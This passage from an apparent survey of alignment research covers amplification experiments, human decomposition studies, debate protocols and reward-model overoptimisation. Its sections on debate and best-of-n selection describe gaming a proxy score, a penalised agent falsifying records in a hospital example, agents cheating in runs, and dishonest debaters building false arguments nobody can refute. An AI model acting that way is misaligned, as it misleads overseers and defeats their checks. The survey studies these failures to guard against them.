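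| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask about the remaining distance | 24,000 |

The first task is like following directions among 64 numbered seats, each with a card showing which seat its occupant should take next. Suppose the question is where the person in seat 5 will be after 50 moves. H asks X where 25 moves from seat 5 lead, and X returns seat 12. H then asks where 25 moves from seat 12 lead, and gives the result as its answer. If the number of moves is odd, H also reads one card itself.

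H can answer questions about two or three moves just by reading the cards, so X learns those first. H can then use X to answer questions about four to seven moves, which X learns next, and so on through 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. The answers X is trained to give therefore keep changing as it learns.

X was always less accurate than the team it was copying. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from X. Suppose copying adds an error rate of 0.1% at each level and the team fails if either of two subanswers is wrong. X's error rate is then 0.1% at the first level, 0.3% at the second and about 3.1% at the fifth. This growth stays manageable because halving the number of moves each time means that even 63 moves require only five levels.

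X could also correct these errors over time, because it continued to practise the easier questions, and each improvement there gave it better answers to learn from at the next level. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of its training answers. Its accuracy dropped at each increase and then recovered. The team also used an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one, which seemed to stabilise training.

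The shortest-path task shows that it can sometimes help for H to ask X the same question H is trying to answer. To find the first step from A to B, H asks X for that step, then gets a second suggestion by asking again or picking a random neighbour of A. H checks that both suggestions are neighbours of A and uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. X's first suggestions are guesses, but the checks and comparisons let X gradually find better ones. If the replies are inconsistent, H can return a question mark instead of an answer.

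On all five tasks, IDA learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match that model, because IDA had less information to learn from. The direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. If H were a person who took a minute per call, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours. Ten million correct answers at the same speed would take about 80 years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because learning how a person divides up a messy problem is much harder than learning these fixed rules.

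IDA used about twice as much computation per question. Each training answer required three to ten calls to both X and H′, the model that learned to imitate H, but X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. Processing each set of facts once and then asking many questions about it made training about ten times faster. A task with a new document for every question would not get this speedup.

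### An overseer that makes mistakes

The program in these experiments never made mistakes, but a person would make some. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, adapted the 2018 code with William Saunders and added failures by the overseer, the team whose answers X learns from. Möhn wanted to know when amplification and distillation make such failures more or less common, and whether IDA would need a separate way to correct them.

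In a first set of experiments with a very small model on easy versions of the permutation task, X learned to be more reliable than its overseer. Möhn found this encouraging but said the other results either confirmed what was already clear or were spoiled by mistakes. Möhn had planned to test a version of IDA trained by reward, but left AI alignment research in 2020.

Different kinds of mistakes may explain why this result differs from the earlier finding that X was always less accurate than the team. If an overseer gives the right answer 90% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the right answer is by far the most common, and a model that always gives the most likely answer can learn to be right every time. But if the overseer always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, X will learn those wrong answers. In the original experiments, most of the team's mistakes came from X, so they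 were more likely to be consistent. A person's misconceptions would probably be consistent too.

### Addition without an answer key

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) later used a similar cycle to teach language models addition. They first trained a model with 582 million parameters on correct sums of up to six digits. It learned both to answer immediately and to simplify a sum by removing the last digit of each number. The model then made its own training data for longer sums by working through them in steps (amplification), and learned to give the resulting answers directly (distillation).

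The main danger was what Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching", in which each version of the model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds more. To reduce it, the model guessed the full answer after each simplification and took a majority vote of its guesses. It also solved several equivalent versions of each problem and discarded the answers if they disagreed too much. With these checks, the model went through 22 rounds of self-improvement and learned to add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy before accumulated errors ended the training.

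Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) went further in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Their models progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off, and also learned from their own solutions to steadily harder mazes and text-manipulation problems. In some cases, keeping only correct solutions made performance on harder problems improve exponentially from round to round.

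The 29-digit limit was therefore not fundamental to this kind of training. But addition suits this training unusually well, because the same short procedure works for numbers of any length and two ways of doing a sum must give the same answer.

### What small tasks leave out

In the quantilizer experiments, the researchers chose the hidden costs themselves and could see afterwards which value of q worked best. A hospital would have to choose q beforehand, without knowing which plans were harmful. The agents could not build a maximiser or gain lasting influence over later decisions, so the experiments did not test those risks.

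Even perfect accuracy in the 2018 IDA experiments would not show that a more capable model, trained in the same way, was trying to help. The trained model was a small network that answered questions about permutations and graphs. It had no way to learn that people were training it, and nothing to gain by giving a wrong answer.

These experiments also used strings of symbols instead of natural language. Each fact or question had two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30, and each symbol had a fixed meaning. Subquestions therefore could not be ambiguous, and wrong answers could not be misleadingly persuasive. Christiano and colleagues could also make sure that the training questions covered every subquestion, whereas nobody could list in advance every subquestion that might come up in comparing two transit systems.

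The experiments' largest omission was that they used no human participants. A programmer had already worked out how to divide each problem, and this method was certain to give the right answer if X answered the parts correctly. The experiments did not show whether people could do this for real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn people's messier methods.

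## Experiments with people working on parts of a problem

IDA needs people to divide problems that nobody has divided before, and to write each part so that someone who hasn't seen the rest can solve it. Researchers have tested whether people can do this since about 2019, mostly with puzzles and questions about long texts. People divide some tasks well, especially when the main difficulty is the amount of reading, but they do much worse when a part can't be understood without knowing the whole problem.

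### Programming in relays

Around 2019 the nonprofit Ought tried a game called relay programming, in which each programmer had about ten minutes to read the earlier players' notes, make some progress on a problem and leave notes for the next person. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. One puzzle is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes.

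The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth later passed on one participant's account. Players spent much of their time catching up and often repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. The account is secondhand, but Wentworth thought it basically matched the official write-up. Some problems did have a part that could be handed to someone else. In the comments on *solving math problems by relay*, a forum post about the game, a player recalled a puzzle that needed a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

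Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had predicted much of this. He expected that a puzzle he could solve alone in five hours would take a relay more than 50 times as long, or at least 1,500 turns. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the length of a turn allows 11 times as much new work. The relay was also harder than IDA in one respect, because each player took over an entire unfinished problem. In IDA each worker gets a separate question, although somebody still has to write it so that it makes sense on its own.

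### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether a group of people can judge if an argument's conclusion is true when each person sees only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes. At least four judges rated every step, and the system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

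Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the system accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones, so it was right on 69% of the claims. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgments, and the best pass mark in effect relied on the most sceptical judge of each step. A different setting gave 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Arguments with quotes but no subclaims reached 65%, which is too close to 69% to show that adding subclaims helped.

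Many mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks spread across the review made this clear, but none fit into a short quote. In other cases the subclaims seemed to support the claim but skipped a step, and judges didn't notice.

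Ought hoped that five-level arguments would eventually work better than two-level ones, but the deeper arguments would need far more reliable judges. If each claim has three subclaims, a two-level argument has four steps and a five-level one has 121. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they accept about 66% of true claims at two levels and almost none at five. To accept 90% of true claims at five levels, they would have to reject fewer than one sound step in 1,000.

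### Summarising books and reading papers

Dividing the work has been more successful with long texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A fixed program cut each book into sections, and the model shortened each section to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. At every stage it also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

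People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries. They compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so they never had to read the whole book. Collecting examples from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and over 15% scored five. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. Ratings were also lower for whole books than for any single stage, because errors at each stage carried over into the next.

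Some errors came from dividing the book into sections. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may seem important only once the reader knows the ending. The final summary could also miss a slow build-up of resentment, because each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary. Summarising each section more skilfully would not fix these problems, since someone who sees only one section can't tell which details matter to the whole book.

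The study also compared two ways of learning from people, which is relevant to whether distillation should use imitation or reward. On single sections, a smaller model trained on 10,000 example summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples, and people compared summaries three times as fast as they wrote them. Wu and colleagues did not take IDA's last step, which would be to train a model to summarize a book directly.

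Ought later worked on answering questions about scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer divided a question into steps for a language model, ran the program on papers for which the correct answers were known, found the steps that failed, and divided or rewrote them. The simple method in the table picks the most relevant paragraph and answers from it alone.

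| Question | Simple method | Final division |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, although the 65% is based on only 20 papers. Most of the improvement came from helping the model find relevant passages in a long text. To detect placebos, the developers had copied their own reasoning, which was to list the groups in the trial and check whether any received a placebo, but this contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement on that task came from asking about every paragraph in turn, and a simple keyword search did almost as well, at 94%. The developers could also check each version against correct answers, which would not exist for the tasks that IDA is meant for.

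### Letting a model do the dividing

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, reversed the roles by having the language model GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and answer them. People then answered the parts on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The study used questions on which its confidence was lowest.

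With help, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual questions that call for a search. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided up the subject matter of a conversation, which did not help people judge whether a speaker was being deceptive. This exception is worrying for IDA because its overseers may have to detect deception in the models they train.

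The figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight sets. Participants also saw all the parts and the model's suggested answers, so the study does not show how well they would do with one part alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unresolved whether the parts of an open-ended problem in AI safety research are easier to judge than the whole. One part it gives as an example is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming, and experts may disagree about that too.

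### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a proposal related to IDA, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in experiments with 507 people in total, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Reading a debate about an unfamiliar technology raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve it. The higher figure is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debates were also short enough for every judge to read in full. In a debate too long for that, the honest side has to lead the judge to the step where the other side went wrong.

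Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Standard tests prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors, which nobody has published. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no actual factor. The opponent knows that one of these assertions must be false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could learn to distrust this argument, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

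A general way to defend a false answer is to pick a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true, then assert both that it is true and that it implies the answer. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because in both cases every step the judge checks seems fine and the opponent insists there must be a mistake somewhere.

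IDA can run into this problem without anyone trying to deceive. According to a comment under the post, the equivalent in IDA is dividing a question into parts that include some the model cannot answer. Suppose X knows from old records that the proposed tram tunnel would hit a flooded mine, but not where. If H asks whether the tunnel would hit a mine, X warns H. But if H asks about each of 1,000 stretches of the tunnel, X can honestly say that each is 99.9% likely to be safe, and H may conclude that the whole tunnel is safe even though X knew it was not.

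### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed new rules under which the honest side does not have to locate the flaw:

1. A prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and can also state how they depend on each other.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
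4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

For example, a dishonest prover might claim that the tunnel is safe and split it into ten stretches. The estimator replies that exactly one stretch is unsafe and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each stretch is then 90% likely to be safe, even though the tunnel is certainly unsafe. If the prover always bets that 90% is too low, and a person then checks the chosen stretch, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing unless it knows something about the mine's location that the estimator has missed.

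Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the provers' can prevent dishonest provers from profiting on average. Their proof that an honest prover can win also requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For instance, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, about a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100. If each step fails 1% of the time and no two steps fail together, the argument always fails.

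With d rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, this is 1 in 256 if ρ = 4 and 1 in 100 million if ρ = 100. The limit on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. In practice, the method therefore suits conclusions that rest on several independent pieces of evidence. An honest prover may lose with a long proof in which every step matters, even if the proof is correct.

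Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it settled the problem, because the honest physics arguments were long and fragile in this way. The main theorem also needed repair because the original definition of stability contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed in the July 2026 version.

IDA could borrow part of the idea. If H asked how the answers about the tunnel depended on each other, X could report that exactly one stretch was unsafe, but H would still have to realise that the question was worth asking.

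### What organisations suggest

In a deliberately one-sided post in 2022, Wentworth argued that the relay's failure should not have surprised anyone who had worked in a company. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but their organisations still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's job ends and another's begins. Selection makes this worse, because if workers pass on whichever answers seem most urgent or persuasive, those answers will reach the top of the tree whether or not they are true.

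Wentworth also pointed to business owners who need contracts. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who is also a legal expert would write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries. An engineer who commented on the post described similar trouble in design teams of ten, where members constantly had to explain things to each other. The best fix for a laser problem might be to change an algorithm, so someone had to understand both. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

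Wei Dai argued that economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests, which copies of one model should not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared an aim. Shah added that copies need to learn a good way of working together only once, whereas a company has to train every new employee.

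The more basic reply is that IDA needs only a small gain in each round, so a relay that fails on a five-hour puzzle is weak evidence against it. But Wentworth also argues that IDA needs nearly every kind of problem to be divisible, including all the subproblems, though he accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. If one essential kind of problem can't be divided, a small gain per round on the others won't make up for it.

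In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to choose one or give their own. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, which indicates roughly how small the gain over the model can be. People improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly when the model was wrong. Training a new model on those answers would therefore add little to what the old one could already do. The participants came from an online panel and could not put their own subquestions to the model, so a skilled person with several copies of the model to consult might add more.

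## Choosing among language model outputs: tests of limited optimisation

Developers often improve a language model's answers with best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer, so its score is a proxy utility. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, since no answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model. The studies below measure how far a flawed score can be optimised before the answers get worse, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. None of them tests a quantilizer itself.

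### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score below it. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. It follows, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note, that best-of-n makes an answer of rank u

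n × u^(n−1)

times as likely as before. This factor is largest at the very top, where it equals n.

A 0.1-quantilizer makes every answer in the top tenth 10 times as likely and excludes the rest. Best-of-10 favours top answers less sharply, making an answer at the 95th percentile 6.3 times as likely and picking one from outside the top tenth 35% of the time. The last row of the table applies both methods to the four hospital plans.

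| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 10 times | 10 times |
| Average rank of the chosen answer | 0.95 | 0.909 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 2.30 nats | 1.40 nats |
| χ² divergence from the base model | 9 | 4.26 |
| Net value in the hospital example | 4.39 | 2.98 |

The quantilizer performs better than best-of-10 under the same limit, as its optimality proof implies. Both methods falsify the arrival times about 0.1% of the time, but best-of-10 selects only small changes to the rota much more often. The quantilizer needs more computation. A system could approximate it by drawing 100 answers and picking one at random from the best ten, which gives an average rank of 0.946.

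If the aim is to limit KL divergence instead, best-of-n does better. A quantilizer limited to 1.40 nats has to keep the top 25% of answers, and its average rank falls to 0.88. But the largest increase in any answer's probability matters more to someone worried about a rare disaster, because KL divergence measures how far behaviour moves overall.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence, so that the model maximises

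expected U − β × KL(P‖γ),

where P is the new distribution of answers and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

P\*(a) = γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting P\* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P\*). The first term does not depend on P, and the second is zero only when P equals P\*, so any other distribution does worse.

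An answer's probability is therefore multiplied by exp(U/β)/Z. If U always lies between 0 and some maximum R, this factor is at most exp(R/β). If U has no maximum, no value of β guarantees a limit that holds for every answer.

In the hospital example, with β at 20, the penalised agent hardly changes its ordinary behaviour, hiring the nurse 10.6% of the time instead of 9%. But it falsifies the arrival times 1.4% of the time, which is 136 times as often as the managers do. Its total KL divergence is only 0.06 nats. If falsification scored 200 points instead of 100, the agent would choose it 67% of the time. A quantilizer would behave the same with either score, because the ranking of the plans would not change.

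Replacing scores with ranks removes this problem, since ranks cannot exceed 1. The penalised optimum with the same average rank as best-of-10 makes no answer more than about 11 times as likely, and its KL divergence is less than 0.01 nats below that of best-of-10. Sampling from the exact optimum is impractical for a language model because computing Z means summing over every possible answer. Khalaf and colleagues propose an approximation, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's at the same average rank. By their formula, it also limits the factor by which any answer's probability can grow, as a quantilizer does, and the limit equals the average number of draws.

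### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL limit can fail badly when unbounded scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For any such score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The policy does this by making a tiny number of extreme answers more common. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000,000 from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. This second policy makes the extreme answers ten trillion times as likely. A quantilizer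 could do this only if q were one in ten trillion or less.

If the extreme scores are errors, such a policy achieves no more true utility than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorems the policy only fails to improve on the base model.

A quantilizer can still fail when its score contains errors. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does with a suitable q. They modelled the score as true utility plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true utility, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true utility back to the base model's level, because nearly all the top scores come from large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and the true utility has no upper limit, raising the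 threshold increases the average true utility without limit.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. In one of their examples, the score is exact for unusually good or bad answers but very noisy for ordinary ones. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores all go to ordinary answers that happened to have large positive errors, so extreme selection again produces no improvement.

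Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that would get extreme scores from the larger model. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered very few of the possible strings, and the errors could still depend on quality even if the scores are light-tailed.

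### Where higher scores stop helping

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and provided the "true" score. It labelled pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. As selection by the smaller models grew stronger, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, its gain over the base model closely followed

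d × (a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. After fitting the formula to values of n up to 1,000, they confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

By this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the true score peaked at n = 10, for example, best-of-n would be no better than a single draw by about n = 740. Larger reward models and more training data moved the peak higher.

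Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

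In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated these experiments and asked how much selection a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The largest gain from best-of-n, across all values of n (the number of answers drawn), grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They found the same pattern when they approximated the optimum of KL-penalised training instead of using best-of-n.

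Their theory explains why more data helps so slowly. It treats the task as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a question and K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K, the KL divergence from the base model, exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further from the base model cannot raise this ceiling. Squaring the amount of data raises it by only about 41%. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln n − 1, so the largest useful n can grow at most roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

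This is consistent with Gillen's proposal that designers should optimise harder only when they have better evidence about the score. But the theory is about average gains and leaves out the rare, very harmful answers that quantilizers are meant to guard against. Its fit to the data is also less decisive than it looks, because a formula using the plain logarithm fitted almost exactly as well for the smallest proxy.

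### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the true score changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, designers could look for the peak and stop increasing n there.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true score, which is too broad. Suppose that answers are correct if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 95% at n = 3,000. Designers who see performance fall therefore cannot be sure that it will keep falling, or that the first peak they find is the highest. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality has at most one peak or trough as the proxy rank increases.

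Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to ranks. It then calculates how the average true score would change with n, and finds the value of n at which the change is zero. It can also tune both Best-of-Poisson and a softer version of best-of-n that chooses randomly among the draws, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be chosen.

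One test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Small reward models, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, scored the answers. When the true score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning found a setting near the peak. For some reward models, whose scores disagreed with the true score throughout, it was best not to select at all. This matches the quantilizer theory, in which imitation is best when the score is bad enough.

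HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers to find these settings. Designers may be able to get those scores from an expensive judge and then use a cheaper score for everyday selection. But such a judge may not exist for the tasks that motivated quantilizers.

### Penalties for unusual answers

Huang, Block and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n can keep getting worse as n grows. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the base model's answers. The loss from selecting on these errors is at most about √n × ε, and on some problems it is nearly that large.

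Taylor's limit uses the average error and grows in proportion to n. The limit based on ε grows more slowly, but it uses squared errors, which gives rare, enormous errors much more weight. In the hospital example, the average hidden cost is 0.1 points and ε is 10. For n = 10, Taylor's limit on the expected hidden cost is 1 point, while the limit based on ε is about 32. Designers who can estimate both quantities can use whichever limit is lower.

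Huang and colleagues replace best-of-n with a method that penalises χ² divergence. It multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and excludes answers below the cutoff. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty's strength is 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit would be about 22,000 times.

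The system draws answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability based on its score. Extra draws make the result more accurate without selecting more strongly, because the penalty sets the optimisation pressure. A quantilizer has the same advantage if q stays fixed while the number of draws increases. In best-of-n, the number of draws, n, determines both the amount of computation and the optimisation pressure.

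In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini at n = 8,192, the benefit of the χ² method depended on the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also reported the χ² method's results at the best penalty strength for each task, and finding that strength again requires the true answers.

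Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. They keep best-of-n but subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. To identify these answers, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. If the network predicts poorly for a new answer, that answer is probably unlike the typical ones.

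The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and values of n up to 512. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward score | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
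| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage from large n, even though the small network had been trained only on GSM8K problems. In one case, the reward model's top-ranked answer to a question about laundry was long and wrong. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th out of 1,000.

On the two harder tasks, however, selecting the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that the reward model judged answers poorly on those tasks, and that most of the benefit came from staying close to typical answers. Like a quantilizer, the system would seldom choose a brilliant answer that the base model almost never gives, because that answer would also look unfamiliar.

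These experiments show more about usefulness than safety, because wrong answers are common in them and the quantilizer's limit helps only with rare faults. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, best-of-512 could return a dangerous answer as often as about once in 195 questions. In an accuracy test, such an answer would count as an ordinary mistake, if it came up at all.

### Restraining agents

Long plans pose a further problem for agents, because a separate limit on each action weakens as actions accumulate. *MONA* (2025) proposes a restraint that requires neither q nor a base distribution. The agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards are not used to train earlier choices, so training does not encourage long strategies whose purpose the overseer cannot see.

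This resembles Christiano's plan for IDA, in which the assisted person rates how reasonable each action seems. It avoids having to choose q and find a safe γ, but relies on the overseer's foresight instead. The overseer's approval is still a proxy utility, and an action that misleads the overseer straight away can get a high rating.

How often a quantilizer cheats depends on how often the agent it is built on cheats. Suppose one agent cheats in 1% of its runs and another in half of them. A 0.1-quantilizer that selects once among whole runs could cheat in up to 10% of its runs if built on the first agent, and in all of them if built on the second.

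## Language models trained on the work of amplified language models

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. If developers also train the model on the answers they select, it learns to do in one attempt what used to take many. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. This alternates amplification with distillation, as IDA does, but the two methods differ in how they determine which answers the model should copy.

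### The loop in current training

A developer can amplify a language model by letting it reason at length, attempt a problem many times, run code, or hand parts of the work to helper agents. In the simplest training loop, a program checks the attempts and discards those with wrong final answers, and the model trains on the rest.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes rewards for automatically checkable answers as a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including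 a success.

| | IDA | Training on checked answers or learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | A person, or a model of the person, consults copies of the model | The model thinks for longer, tries repeatedly, or uses tools and helper agents |
| Who divides the problem | The person | Usually the model |
| What the model learns to give | The assisted person's answer, or answers that the assisted person rates highly | Answers that pass a check or score well with a reward model |
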